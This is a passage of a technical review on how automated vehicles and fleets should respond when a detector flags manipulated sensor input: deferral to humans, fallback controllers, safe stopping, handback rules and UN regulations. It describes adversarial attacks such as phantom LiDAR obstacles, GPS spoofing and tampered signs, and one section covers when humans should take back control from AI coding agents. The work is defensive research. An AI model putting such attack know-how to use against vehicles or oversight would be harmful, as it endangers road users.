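- τⱼ is the total cost of the other decision-makers' errors on this example. Training therefore favours j most strongly when the others would get the example wrong.
- Δ(x, j) lists the gaps between j's score and everyone else's. The maximum is taken over every altered input x′ within a set distance of x, so this part is large if a small alteration could shift the gaps and change who receives the case.
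- ν sets how much resistance to alteration counts against ordinary accuracy.

The paper proves a consistency guarantee, which roughly means that the rule's worst-case deferral loss approaches the best achievable as training minimizes a closely related loss. The proof assumes that the machine's own model is also as good as it can be and that the rejector is flexible enough. For the smoother loss above, which is easier to train with, the proof gives an upper limit that need not shrink to zero. The guarantee covers only alterations within the chosen distance, and it does not ensure any particular accuracy or limit how many cases a person receives.

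In tests with simulated experts on a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, an attack on an ordinary deferral rule cut the system's accuracy from 72.8 to 17.2 per cent. With robust training, accuracy under attack was 49.8 per cent. When the attacker tried to send every case to a weak expert, robust training raised accuracy from 13.4 to 64.8 per cent. However, it lowered accuracy on untouched images from 72.8 to 67.0 per cent. On the harder task of finding objects in photographs, robust training lowered a standard accuracy score only from 44.4 to 43.9 on untouched images and raised it from 9.7 to 39.0 under attack.

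These are large gains, but they leave gaps for a robotaxi fleet. The experiments measured accuracy but not how many cases each expert received, although the paper lists overload as a danger. The theory also assumes that the alteration affects only the rejector and doesn't change the machine's or the experts' answers, but a tampered stop sign fools the classifier too. And if an attacker makes a scene truly ambiguous, asking for help is the correct response, so a rule that resists manipulation will still trigger a request.

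### Deferral when assistants are scarce

The decision rule for a single vehicle treated k, the penalty for an interruption, as a constant, but in a fleet it depends on the queue. While assistants are idle, a request takes 30 seconds of one assistant's time. Once all 12 are busy, each request also delays every vehicle behind it by about 2.5 seconds, which adds up to about 21 minutes of waiting if 500 vehicles are queued behind it. A flag may therefore justify a request on a quiet afternoon but not during a blackout.

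The number of available people changes with shifts and days off, and a fixed penalty for each deferral would not adjust to this. In *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024) therefore apply workload limits when the system is in use, not during training. One model estimates how likely the machine is to be right about each case, and another does the same for each person. An optimiser then assigns all the cases together to minimise the expected cost of errors without exceeding anyone's capacity.

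In an invented example, two cars need help and only one assistant is free. The first car is 90 per cent likely to be right by itself, and the assistant would raise that to 99 per cent. The second is 60 per cent likely to be right, and the assistant would raise that to 95 per cent. If errors by either car are equally harmful, the assistant should help the second, because the gain is 35 percentage points instead of 9. If an error by the first car would be ten times as harmful, the assistant should help the first.

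Alves and colleagues tested the method on alerts about possible financial fraud, with teams of nine simulated analysts. It reduced the cost of errors by 8.4 per cent on average compared with other methods. The benefit might differ for a robotaxi operator, because fraud alerts can wait while a computer assigns them in batches, whereas requests from vehicles arrive continuously and a car at a junction can't wait long for a better match. The operator would also need to estimate how often each assistant errs on each kind of question. The data for this estimate are easier to collect because the method needs only one person's answer per training case.

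Their paper also gives a reason to be wary of training a classifier to ignore the cases that people handle well, as Mozannar and Sontag's method allows. Such a classifier is weakest on the cases it would pass to a person, so the system performs badly if nobody is available. A car in a fleet should therefore learn to handle dark signals and doubtful signs as well as it can, even if an assistant normally confirms its choice.

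### Keeping the queue under control

Spare staff are the simplest protection against ordinary fluctuations in demand. In the queue example, three extra assistants cut the average wait from 34 seconds to 1.4. But a sixfold surge would require at least 50 assistants, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day. An operator could train other employees as a reserve, but they would have to be certified for the right tasks before the emergency. The operator should also staff the emergency services' hotline separately, so that a surge in requests from cars doesn't leave a fire dispatcher on hold.

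Prioritising requests reduces the harm a queue causes, even though it doesn't shorten the queue. A car blocking an ambulance should come before one that is parked safely, regardless of which request arrived first. The order can also affect how fast a jam clears. Smith noticed that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others, so assistants may have to free certain cars before the rest can move. A system that handles each request separately will not identify that order.

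Grouping requests that have a common cause can remove most of the work. If 90 of the 100 requests a minute in the example concern dark signals, one instruction to the whole fleet leaves ten a minute, well within the capacity of 12 assistants. Waymo's regional marking does this for power cuts. For suspicious signs, the operator could group flags by location, have one assistant examine the sign, and send the answer to every approaching car. A mistake would then affect all of those cars, whereas the wrong answer in Austin sent one car past a school bus. A second assistant should therefore check any answer that many vehicles will use.

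When these measures are not enough, the operator has to reduce the number of vehicles on the road. Zoox says in its letter that it monitors how busy its assistants are and, if necessary, will make fewer robotaxis available, bring in more assistants or move work to another centre. An operator may have to withdraw most of its fleet. If each vehicle makes six requests an hour, 12 assistants can support only 240 vehicles, so the queue would keep growing even after half of a fleet of 1,000 was withdrawn.

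Suspending service early matters because withdrawing cars also creates work. A car driving back to its depot through a blacked-out district may need help at several junctions. In San Francisco, the city received the most reports in the two hours after Waymo suspended service. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves, which seems better than recalling them all at once. An automatic trigger, such as requests exceeding capacity for three minutes, would start the suspension when about 200 cars in the example were waiting, instead of 760. An attacker could then shut down the service by provoking requests, but losing robotaxis in a district for an evening is less harmful than having them block ambulances. To limit the disruption, the operator should suspend only the affected area where it can.

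## What can the system do before or instead of handing over, and when should it take control back?

Remote assistants are scarce and drivers often have too little time to respond, so it matters how much a vehicle can do by itself after its detector flags an input. The responses below range from those that need no human involvement to a full handover of control. A vehicle can combine them, for instance by slowing down and ignoring the suspect sensor while it waits for a person to answer.

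### Slowing down while gathering evidence

Slowing down gently does little harm when a flag is false, so even a weak flag can justify it. In the earlier example, a flag from the detector with a 1 per cent false alarm rate meant only about a 0.1 per cent chance of an attack, which was too low to justify a handover. Suppose easing off the accelerator cuts the machine's risk of harm in an attack from 0.5 to 0.3, and raises its risk in a false alarm only from 0.0001 to 0.00012. By the same decision rule, the machine should slow down if the chance of an attack exceeds 0.01 per cent.

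This response suits tampered signs and doubtful objects some way ahead, because the detector gets more frames for each metre the car travels. It does little against an attack that steers the car out of its lane within a second.

Waiting for more frames is riskier at full speed. *AdROD* (2026) simulated a car approaching a tampered stop sign. Without a defence, the car's performance worsened rapidly as its speed rose. One version of the paper's defence acted only after the car had lost track of the sign for a set number of frames, and this delay used up more braking distance at high speeds.

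Emergency braking involves a similar choice between acting at once and waiting for confirmation. Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025), in *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, fed false detections to standard safety controllers in a driving simulator. A phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of motorway runs. The time gap between vehicles then fell below 1.2 seconds in 38.7 per cent of the affected runs, which created a risk of rear-end collisions. In nearly three-quarters of the false brakings, the phantom lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so requiring an obstacle to persist for 0.3 seconds before braking would have prevented most of them. Ganiuly and colleagues tested safeguards that included a persistence rule and slowing cautiously when detections became unstable. They report fewer false emergency responses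 and a lower risk of collision.

However, a persistence rule can make things worse if an attack hides real objects. When the vehicle ahead disappeared from the simulated car's detections for more than 0.4 seconds, the controller treated it as a new object when it reappeared. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. Making the car wait again for the object to persist would add to that delay. Braking gently during the wait would recover some of the lost time and give a following driver more warning than an emergency stop.

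### Relying on an unaffected sensor

If an attack affects only one sensor, the vehicle may be able to continue without it. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) outlines a design in which a car makes three sets of predictions, one from the camera alone, one mainly from radar and one from both. A reliability module would weight each set, shifting weight to the radar predictions if the camera became unreliable. The weights always add up to 1, so the car would still use these predictions even if all three sets were poor, and it would need a separate rule for when to stop. Radar also can't read signs, so shifting weight to it wouldn't help with a tampered stop sign.

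The vehicle also has to identify which sensor to ignore. Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks*, examined an earlier recovery method that ignores every sensor after an alert and steers from records of the vehicle's past states. They attacked two of a drone's five sensors during take-off. Without a live measurement of its height, the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10. When they attacked during landing, the drone took about 20 seconds too long to land and came down 15 metres from its target.

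The DeLorean system works out which sensors the attack has affected, drops only those, and reconstructs the missing information from data recorded before the attack. In tests on four real and two simulated vehicles, it recovered from 93 per cent of attacks on multiple sensors. Its diagnosis is independent of the detector, so it provides a second check on each flag. Needless recoveries were about a quarter as common as with three other diagnosis methods.

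DeLorean assumes that the vehicle starts in a place free of attacks and that nothing is in its way. If the attack began before take-off, the stored records would be false too. Assuming a clear path is reasonable for many drone flights, but not for most driving.

### Switching to a simpler controller

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) describes the three parts of the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered. A high-performance controller, often a neural network, normally drives the vehicle. A safe controller can do less, perhaps only slow down and stop, but is simple enough for engineers to analyse thoroughly. A safety monitor selects which controller drives.

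The monitor must switch while the safe controller can still prevent harm. If the safe controller can only brake, and the car needs 14 metres to stop, switching 10 metres before an obstacle is too late. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that a safe switching rule depends on how well engineers can describe the set of states from which the safe controller can recover. The system switches too often if they underestimate that set, and may switch too late if they overestimate it.

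Nesti and colleagues built a small rover on this principle. Its neural network ran on a part of the computer with internet access, while the safe controller and monitor ran on an isolated part and used only lidar. The monitor defined three zones by distance from an obstacle. The safe controller limited the rover to 1.5 metres a second in the first zone and 1 metre a second in the second, and stopped it in the third. A human operator had to acknowledge the stop before the network could drive again.

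A cardboard box thrown in front of the rover triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. The researchers also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The safe controller capped the speed near walls, and the rover finished its course of about 20 metres without a safety stop. The tests took place in a laboratory corridor, and the simulated attacker could not reach the lidar or the safe controller. Simplex is suited to handling such attacks on the main controller's software or camera, but it can fail if the backup relies on a sensor that the attacker has also deceived.

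A backup that works correctly can still be too cautious. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (*Synergistic Simplex*, 2026) improved a design that uses lidar to check for obstacles the main system has missed. In a simulator, they made the main system miss a parked obstacle in the car's lane. Without a backup, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. With either the old or the new design, it stopped in time in every run. They then moved the obstacle to a neighbouring lane, where it was harmless. With the old design, the car often braked anyway and finished only one run in ten. The new design used the main system's lane detection to judge whether the obstacle was in the way, and the car finished seven in ten.

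The improvement makes the backup depend partly on the system it is supposed to check. Let f₁ be the probability that faulty lane detection causes a failure by itself, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle causes a failure if the backup doesn't intervene, and f₃ the probability that faulty lane detection also misleads the backup. If lane and obstacle detection are both wrong, the probability of failure is f₁ with the old design and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new one. For example, if f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5, the probability of failure rises from 20 to 52 per cent, compared with 84 per cent without a backup.

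Bansal and colleagues accept this because the old design's guarantee didn't cover double faults either. They also assume working sensors and stationary obstacles. An attacker weakens these assumptions, because lane and obstacle detection use the same sensor data and one attack could mislead both. The guarantee covers only whether an obstacle is present, so neither design would stop for a tampered stop sign.

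### Stopping in the right place

A minimal risk manoeuvre is suitable when an attack leaves the vehicle unable to continue but still able to stop under control. Despite its name, the manoeuvre may still be dangerous, because it is only the least risky option available. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) argues that a vehicle cannot minimise risk without assessing its surroundings, and that simply stopping may leave an unacceptable risk.

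The risk of stopping depends heavily on where the car stops. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, compare stopping in a traffic lane with stopping on the shoulder. Stopping in a motorway lane is usually unsafe because the traffic behind is moving much faster. The speed difference is smaller on urban and rural roads. The hard shoulder usually carries the least risk. A car that has stopped in a lane might be able to move slowly to the shoulder, but on the way it could swerve into a worse position, lose its connection to the remote operator, or confuse drivers who expected it to stay still. Kröger and Brettin base their comparison on reasoning rather than measured risks.

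An attack complicates the manoeuvre because the car may need the suspect sensor to find the shoulder. A car with a false GPS position can still follow visible lane markings to the side of the road. A car that has misread its lane because of a dirt-like patch should not rely on the same reading to pull over, and may do better to slow down in a straight line. Cars should therefore keep track, before anything goes wrong, of where they could stop and which sensors they would need. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car perhaps should not drive where its only possible stop would be unacceptable.

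Steering can work better than braking alone. In *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026) ran 1,880 simulations of emergencies at a T-junction, varying the speed, road friction and time to collision. Evasive steering strategies avoided 81 per cent of collisions and cut the average impact speed to 9.0 km/h, compared with 18.9 km/h for emergency braking alone. Evasive steering could help if an attack had hidden a real obstacle until late, but swerving to avoid a phantom obstacle could make the car hit a real one.

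Stopping can also shift risk to other people. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected public reports of such cases. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach and blocked traffic. In Austin, several cars pulled over because of severe weather and partly blocked the road, including a ramp. In 2026, another car in Austin stopped near a fatal shooting and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle until responders moved the car by hand. None of these cases involved an attack, and a collection of failures cannot show how often stopping works well.

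A drone cannot stop at the side of the road as a car can, and Dash and colleagues warn that landing it automatically after an alert could put it down in dangerous surroundings or deliver it to the attacker.

### Asking a person to check at the right time

Asking a person a question demands less of them than handing over the controls. Asking works well for doubtful signs and slow position errors, if the vehicle can wait and the person has genuine information to check against. The drone operators in the experiment by Elfar and colleagues were wrong about one time in six, so it helps if the system asks at a time when a check is most likely to succeed.

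Elfar and colleagues plan the drone's route and the checks together. They treat the flight as a stochastic game, in which the outcome depends on chance and the players' choices. The drone and its operator play against an attacker who falsifies the drone's position. To avoid detection, the attacker can push the drone only slightly off course at each step. For instance, a drone trying to fly north may go north-east, north or north-west.

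The drone cannot see these pushes, but a standard planner would treat them as visible to both players. The researchers solved this by changing the order of play.

1. The drone makes several moves, which change only its estimated position.
2. The attacker responds to each of those moves, which changes the true position.
3. The operator checks the camera picture against the map, with a chance of success that depends on both positions.
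4. If the check succeeds, the drone corrects its estimate and a new round starts. If it fails, the attacker's moves stay hidden, and the drone can fly on or request another check.

Because the drone commits to its moves first, its plan cannot depend on information it would not have in a real flight.

The planner also needs to predict whether a check will succeed. The researchers trained a model for this on the similarity ratings mentioned earlier. Its inputs were the terrain, roads and landmarks at each location and a measure of how closely the road patterns matched. If the drone reports a location that looks much like its true one, the model predicts that the operator will probably miss the error.

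The planner then looks for the route and check time with the best chance of completing a successful check at a checkpoint without first entering a hazard zone. A limit on the number of checks controls the operator's workload.

In the case study, a simulated drone crossed a 10-by-10 grid. The longer it flew before the first check, the less likely the check was to succeed. Checking after six moves was a good compromise because it needed a shorter detour than nearby alternatives and was about as likely to succeed as checking after seven or eight. Against the worst possible attacker, the planner could guarantee some chance of reaching the target only if it could use more than four checks.

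Elfar and colleagues also asked people to compare the places where an attacked drone might end up on two routes, the planned safe route and the shortest one. People with enough time tended to find the places on the safe route easier to tell apart from the target. People under time pressure showed no clear preference, and said they had mostly chosen the upper picture because they had no time to look at the lower one.

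The model does not account for this effect. In it, an operator gets a limited number of checks, but workload, skill and repetition do not affect accuracy. Planning also slows as the number of moves increases. Building the model took 2.7 seconds for three moves and about an hour and a half for eight, so planners would have to prepare longer schedules before take-off.

### RAIL: blending control, with a human override

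A vehicle can also share control between its normal driving software and a protective response. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (Wasif, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, called RAIL. A driving policy that learned by trial and error proposes an action, and a safety layer modifies it when the risk seems high. A person can override the result at any time.

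RAIL measures three risk cues, each on a scale from 0 to 1.

- The curvature cue compares the curve the car planned with the one it actually drove. A large difference may mean that someone is interfering with the steering.
- The time-to-collision cue rises as the car gets closer, in time, to hitting something.
- The observation-shift cue measures how unusual the lidar readings are compared with normal ones.

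It combines them into an Intrusion Risk Score:

**IRS = 1 − product of (1 − wᵢrᵢ)**

Here rᵢ is the value of a cue and wᵢ is its weight. The weights are 0.3 for curvature, 0.4 for time to collision and 0.3 for observation shift. Suppose the cues are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.5. Multiplying each by its weight gives 0.06, 0.28 and 0.15, so the score is 1 − (0.94 × 0.72 × 0.85), or about 0.42. The score is above RAIL's threshold of 0.3, so the safety layer steps in.

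Wasif and colleagues argue that this formula avoids the underestimation of risk that comes from adding cues together, and that one strong warning is enough to raise the score, but neither claim fits these weights well. Adding the weighted cues in the example gives 0.49, and the formula never gives a higher score than the sum. Only the time-to-collision cue can trigger a response by itself. If the other cues are zero, a curvature or lidar cue at its maximum brings the score only to 0.3, which does not exceed the threshold.

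Once the score passes the threshold, RAIL selects a protective action, such as limiting steering, braking or capping speed, and learns from experience which works best for each pattern of cues. It then blends the two actions:

**u = (1 − α)a + αã**

The policy's action is a, the protective action is ã, and α is the share of control that the protective action receives. If the policy's action is to accelerate at 1 m/s², the protective action is to brake at 3 m/s², and α is 0.5, then the car brakes at 1 m/s². α increases smoothly as the risk rises, which avoids a sudden change. But blending two reasonable actions can produce a bad one. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average goes straight ahead. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* cites the difficulty of formally certifying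 blended control as one reason to consider Simplex instead.

Wasif and colleagues tested RAIL in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, against false control commands and false lidar obstacles. They compared it with PPO, a standard learning method, and with HACO and HAIM, which also learn from human interventions. They measured attack success as the share of attacked drives that ended in a collision or off the road.

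| Attack and method | Success rate | Drives with a human takeover | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| False commands, PPO | 0.23 | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| False commands, HACO | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| False commands, HAIM | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| False commands, RAIL | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| False obstacles, PPO | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| False obstacles, HACO | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| False obstacles, HAIM | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
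| False obstacles, RAIL | 0.80 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

RAIL did best on every measure, with a success rate of 0.85 without attacks. Its largest advantage over HAIM was that it had fewer takeovers and successful attacks, while their success rates were fairly close. Some of the figures are hard to reconcile. Under false commands, HACO's success and attack success rates add up to 1.33. A successful drive reaches its goal without a crash and a successful attack ends in one, so this total is possible only if many of the test drives contained no attack.

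The attack success rate also does not count needless stops. A false obstacle raises the time-to-collision cue just as a real one does, so RAIL may brake for it. An attacker who wanted the car to stop would have succeeded, but the drive would count as safe unless the car crashed or left the road.

Wasif and colleagues record takeovers and include results for a human expert, but they do not say whether the takeovers during attacks came from real people or a simulated operator. They also describe no warning display, report no takeover times, and leave wider testing of human workload to future work. The results are therefore evidence that protective actions can reduce the need for takeovers, but they give no usable estimate of how well people perform when they have to take over.

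### What a takeover request should contain

A full handover suits attacks on a car's electronics or sensors that leave the driver's own view intact. It fails if she cannot act in time or if the takeover request directs her attention to the wrong thing.

When the driver has only a few seconds, a takeover request should start with an action, such as "Brake. Camera unreliable." The driver can then look at the road instead of diagnosing the fault on the dashboard. A request about a suspect sign could also include how the car classified the sign. If the steering still works normally, the request should make clear that the car is still steering.

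A remote assistant needs more detail, because without it they may judge the scene from the attacked sensor. Kröger and Brettin point out that a stopped vehicle's own system is the operator's main source of information. A useful request might read: "The front camera is suspect. Lidar and position agree. The car is stopped in its lane. Is there a stop sign in the earlier image of this junction?" This identifies the doubtful source and an independent one, describes what the car is doing, and ends with one question the assistant can answer.

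A system can name the suspect sensor only if it can diagnose the attack. DeLorean's diagnosis had a true positive rate of 96 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent for attacks on several sensors. Naming the wrong sensor could be worse than naming none, since the person might reject a correct reading and rely on a false one. If the diagnosis is uncertain, the takeover request should list the readings that disagree without identifying any as wrong.

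Apparently no one has published a test of whether telling operators which sensors are suspect and which are trustworthy improves takeovers during an attack. In Gontar and colleagues' experiment, the warned pilots heard only a vague message. Duke University's drone platform, RESCHU-SA, would suit such a test because researchers can simulate GPS attacks on it and configure the warnings that operators see. A good experiment would compare a general warning, one that named the correct sensor and one that named the wrong sensor, and measure both what operators did and how fast they responded.

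### Who authorises a return to automation?

Regulations describe how an automated car should stop in more detail than how it should start again. According to Kröger and Brettin, EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to start again only after self-checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. The standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes, but neither it nor the EU rules give a detailed procedure.

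A self-check alone is a weak basis for resuming automated driving after an attack, because the vehicle may be checking itself with the deceived sensor. Human approval adds little if the person sees only the same data. Requiring both is probably safest. The system would block a return to automated driving until its technical checks passed, and a person would then decide whether the situation was suitable. In a private car this person would be the driver, and in a robotaxi it would be a remote assistant with access to an independent source of data.

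The person also needs the authority to refuse. Kröger and Brettin note that an operator might leave a working car on the hard shoulder because rejoining fast traffic would be more dangerous than staying. In a live lane, waiting is a serious risk, so they recommend checking immediately whether the trip can continue. Sometimes both staying and moving may carry an unacceptable risk.

### How can the system tell that an attack has ended?

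A lack of new detections is poor evidence that an attack is over, because the attacker may have paused or found a way to avoid detection. In RAIL's tests, for example, attacks came in short bursts with longer gaps between them, so a car that returned to normal after a few quiet seconds would soon have been attacked again.

What counts as better evidence depends on the type of attack. The suggestions in this table are based on how each attack works, not on tests of the system taking back control.

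| Attack | Evidence for resuming |
|---|---|
| Tampered sign | The car has obeyed the real sign and passed the place it governs |
| False GPS position | The position has agreed with independent sensors for some time and over some distance |
| Camera interference | The picture has agreed with lidar and nearby landmarks since the car left the area |
| False lidar obstacles | Camera and radar confirm what lidar shows, including real objects |
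| Attack on driving software | Engineers have restored a trusted version and closed the attacker's route into the system |

If an attacker compromises the software on Nesti and colleagues' rover, the program that isolates the two parts of its computer can shut down the compromised part and restore a trusted backup. Restoring the software does not remove the weakness that let the attacker in, so the vehicle may also have to stay disconnected until engineers have fixed that weakness.

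### Separate thresholds for leaving and resuming

If a car used the same threshold to hand over and to take control back, small changes in the risk score could cause repeated switching. Suppose the threshold was 0.30 and the score in four successive seconds was 0.31, 0.29, 0.32 and 0.28. Control would switch between car and driver every second. If the car took control back only when the score fell below 0.15, the driver would keep control throughout. Engineers call this use of separate thresholds hysteresis.

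A minimum time between switches also helps. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) explains that a system can become unstable if it alternates too quickly between two controllers, even if each is stable by itself. It therefore requires a dwell time, a period in which the backup steadies the vehicle before the main controller returns. A person needs several seconds just to regain stable control, so the dwell time should be longer after a human takeover than after a switch between two computers.

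The system can also estimate whether it would soon have to switch again. In *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022), one condition for returning control is that the current safety margin must be at least as large as its rate of change multiplied by a chosen period. If the margin could shrink by 2 units a second and the chosen period is two seconds, a margin of 6 units should last and meets the condition, but a margin of 3 units does not. A stricter version could guarantee no switch during that period, but the backup might then stay in control longer than necessary.

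Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, treat takeover and return as a single optimisation problem. Their work concerns AI coding agents, which write and edit software, and they tested their control method only in synthetic experiments. They start from the idea that one incident can make others more likely for a while. A simplified version of their formula is

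**λ(t) = μ + sum of φ(t − tᵢ)**

λ(t) is the expected rate of incidents at time t, μ is the normal rate, and φ is the extra risk, fading over time, from each past incident at time tᵢ. In an invented example, the normal rate is 0.1 an hour and each incident adds 0.4, which halves every hour. The rate is 0.5 just after an incident and 0.2 two hours later. If a person takes over when the rate exceeds 0.4 and hands back control when it falls to 0.2, she keeps control for two hours. A second incident one hour after the first would extend this to about 3.6 hours.

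Yan and colleagues found some support for this idea in records of real coding agents, where models that included past incidents predicted later ones better than models without them. The evidence is limited because one of the two data sets had only 52 incidents in its test portion.

In the synthetic experiments, a learned policy chose how carefully to check the AI's work and how readily to switch control between the AI and the human. Its score reflected work quality, risk, human effort and a penalty for every switch. Starting with the AI in control, it scored −93.6, compared with −98.1 for never taking over. Starting with the human in control, it scored −94.7, compared with −96.0 for never handing back. When the AI started in control, the human had control for 46.4 per cent of the time in the standard case. This share fell to 0.9 per cent when incidents triggered each other half as strongly,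 and rose to 73.6 per cent when the effect was one and a half times as strong. A higher switching penalty made the policy stay longer with whoever started in control, much as moving two thresholds further apart would.

The model supports having a vehicle consider recent flags as well as the latest reading. But it assumes that the supervisor learns of incidents promptly, which would not be true of attacks that the detector missed. It also controls the probability of a switch rather than its exact timing, and Yan and colleagues exclude emergencies that need an immediate override. Letting the memory of past incidents fade suits faults that subside on their own, but an attacker could wait for it to fade and then attack again.

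## What do laws and standards assume about the person who takes over?

Regulations for cars that let the driver look away from the road govern how the car must alert the driver to take over, how long it must keep driving, and what it must do if nobody responds. The drafters mainly had roadworks, bad weather and broken parts in mind, and the rules suit attacks less well.

### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

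*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's steering and speed for long periods on roads that ban pedestrians and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its scope therefore includes a fake speed limit or a dirt-like patch on a motorway, but not a tampered stop sign at a junction. United Nations treaty records show that the regulation came into force in January 2021 and has 57 parties. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, and the current one allows up to 130 km/h if the car can change lanes by itself to reach a safe stopping place.

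The car must issue a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request, whenever the driver needs to take control. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough that it can still stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings, it must issue the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It must also issue one immediately if a failure prevents it from meeting the regulation.

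| Time since the demand | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Give a visual alert with a sound or vibration, suspend films and other distractions on its own screens, and keep driving |
| By 4 s | Escalate the alert and add vibration |
| 10 s or later | Start a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver has not responded, with hazard lights on and braking that is normally no harder than 4 m/s² |
| After stopping | Stay where it is until someone moves it manually, and keep the automation off until the next engine start |

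Ten seconds is generous compared with measured takeover times, but the car has to drive competently throughout. At 130 km/h it covers 361 metres in that time and needs another 163 metres to stop at 4 m/s². The regulation requires its sensors to cover only 150 metres ahead at that speed, so the car depends on fresh readings throughout the wait. Relying on them is reasonable when the car is approaching roadworks, but in an attack they may be the readings that the detector has flagged.

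The ten-second wait has two exceptions. The car must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, and it may start the minimal risk manoeuvre at once after a severe failure. However, a camera that works perfectly but records a deceptive patch of road has not clearly failed.

Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available. If she leaves her seat for more than a second or unbuckles her belt, the car must issue a transition demand. Otherwise it looks for signs such as blinking, head movement or use of the controls. If fewer than two of these have shown her to be available in the last 30 seconds, the car warns her, and after 15 seconds of warning it must issue a transition demand. A driver who fell asleep just after passing the check could therefore go 45 seconds before the demand and 55 before the car began to stop. At 130 km/h, the car would travel about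 two kilometres in those 55 seconds.

The driver can complete the handover by taking hold of the wheel while the car confirms that she is attentive, for instance by checking that she is looking mainly at the road ahead. She can meet both conditions without understanding what has gone wrong. However, the regulation requires emergency braking to stay on after she takes over. It also allows the car to reduce its steering support gradually, which could help because drivers tend to steer clumsily just after a takeover.

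### The newer UN rules, with and without a driver

A much broader regulation is close to taking effect. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN's vehicle standards forum approved global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June. Governments that belong to the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement have six months from 30 July to object to the resulting Regulation 185, which will fail only if more than a fifth of them object (United Nations, 2026). A UN official quoted in CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* expects it to enter into force in January 2027, so manufacturers cannot yet rely on it as of December 2026.

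*The UN GTR for ADS*, an account by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, describes two classes of automated driving. In the first, a fallback user must take control when asked, and the system must verify that the user is ready before it transfers control. If the user doesn't respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe, controlled state. The second class has no fallback user. *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), from the standards body SAE, proposes clarifying that vehicles of both classes must aim for a safe and legal stopping place when they leave the conditions they were designed for.

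Regulation 157 sets many numerical requirements, whereas the new rules rely mostly on a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough). The law firm Sidley notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that the draft global text set no quantitative performance requirements. Without them, a manufacturer can argue for a response designed for attacks, such as slowing down before asking for help, but much depends on whether the assessor asks how drivers behave when a warning is unexpected and possibly false.

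Some governments already want stricter handover rules. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, lists proposals that Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted for a UN meeting in October 2026. Under these, the vehicle would:

- stop by itself instead of starting a handover if there was too little time for one;
- reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and take full control again if she was not controlling the vehicle safely;
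- treat her as ready only if she was in a position to use the controls and had responded appropriately to the handover.

The sponsors also propose that an advance notice telling the user to prepare should not count as the start of the handover. A weak flag could then trigger the notice without committing the car to giving up control. These changes make sense for attacks as well as for ordinary handovers, but they are still only proposals.

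### Does any rule link an attack to a handover?

Neither UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cyber security, nor Regulation 157 requires a car to hand over control because it has detected a manipulated input. Published summaries of Regulation 185 also mention no such requirement.

Regulation 157 requires the manufacturer to declare the types of situation in which the car will issue a transition demand, and the manufacturer could include a detector's flag among them. But an attack fits the existing categories poorly. The regulation defines an unplanned event as one that is unknown in advance but very likely to happen, and attacks are not very likely. The closest provision is that a single perception malfunction without a failure should not cause a hazardous event. A misread sign seems to be such a malfunction, and the regulation makes the manufacturer, not the driver, responsible for preventing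 the hazard.

For cyberattacks, Regulation 157 requires compliance with Regulation 155, which obliges manufacturers to run a cyber security management system, assess risks throughout a vehicle's life, and monitor for attacks after sale. Each vehicle type must have measures to detect and prevent cyberattacks, support the manufacturer's monitoring, and provide data for forensic analysis. The manufacturer must report to the approval authority at least once a year. These are duties for a security analyst, and none of them requires the car to tell the driver about an attack.

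Regulation 155 may not cover a tampered sign. It defines cyber security as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components, and its list of threats includes false satellite positioning messages. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign never touches the car's electronics. The classifier is arguably part of those electronics, which would make the sticker a threat to them, but a manufacturer could reasonably read the text more narrowly.

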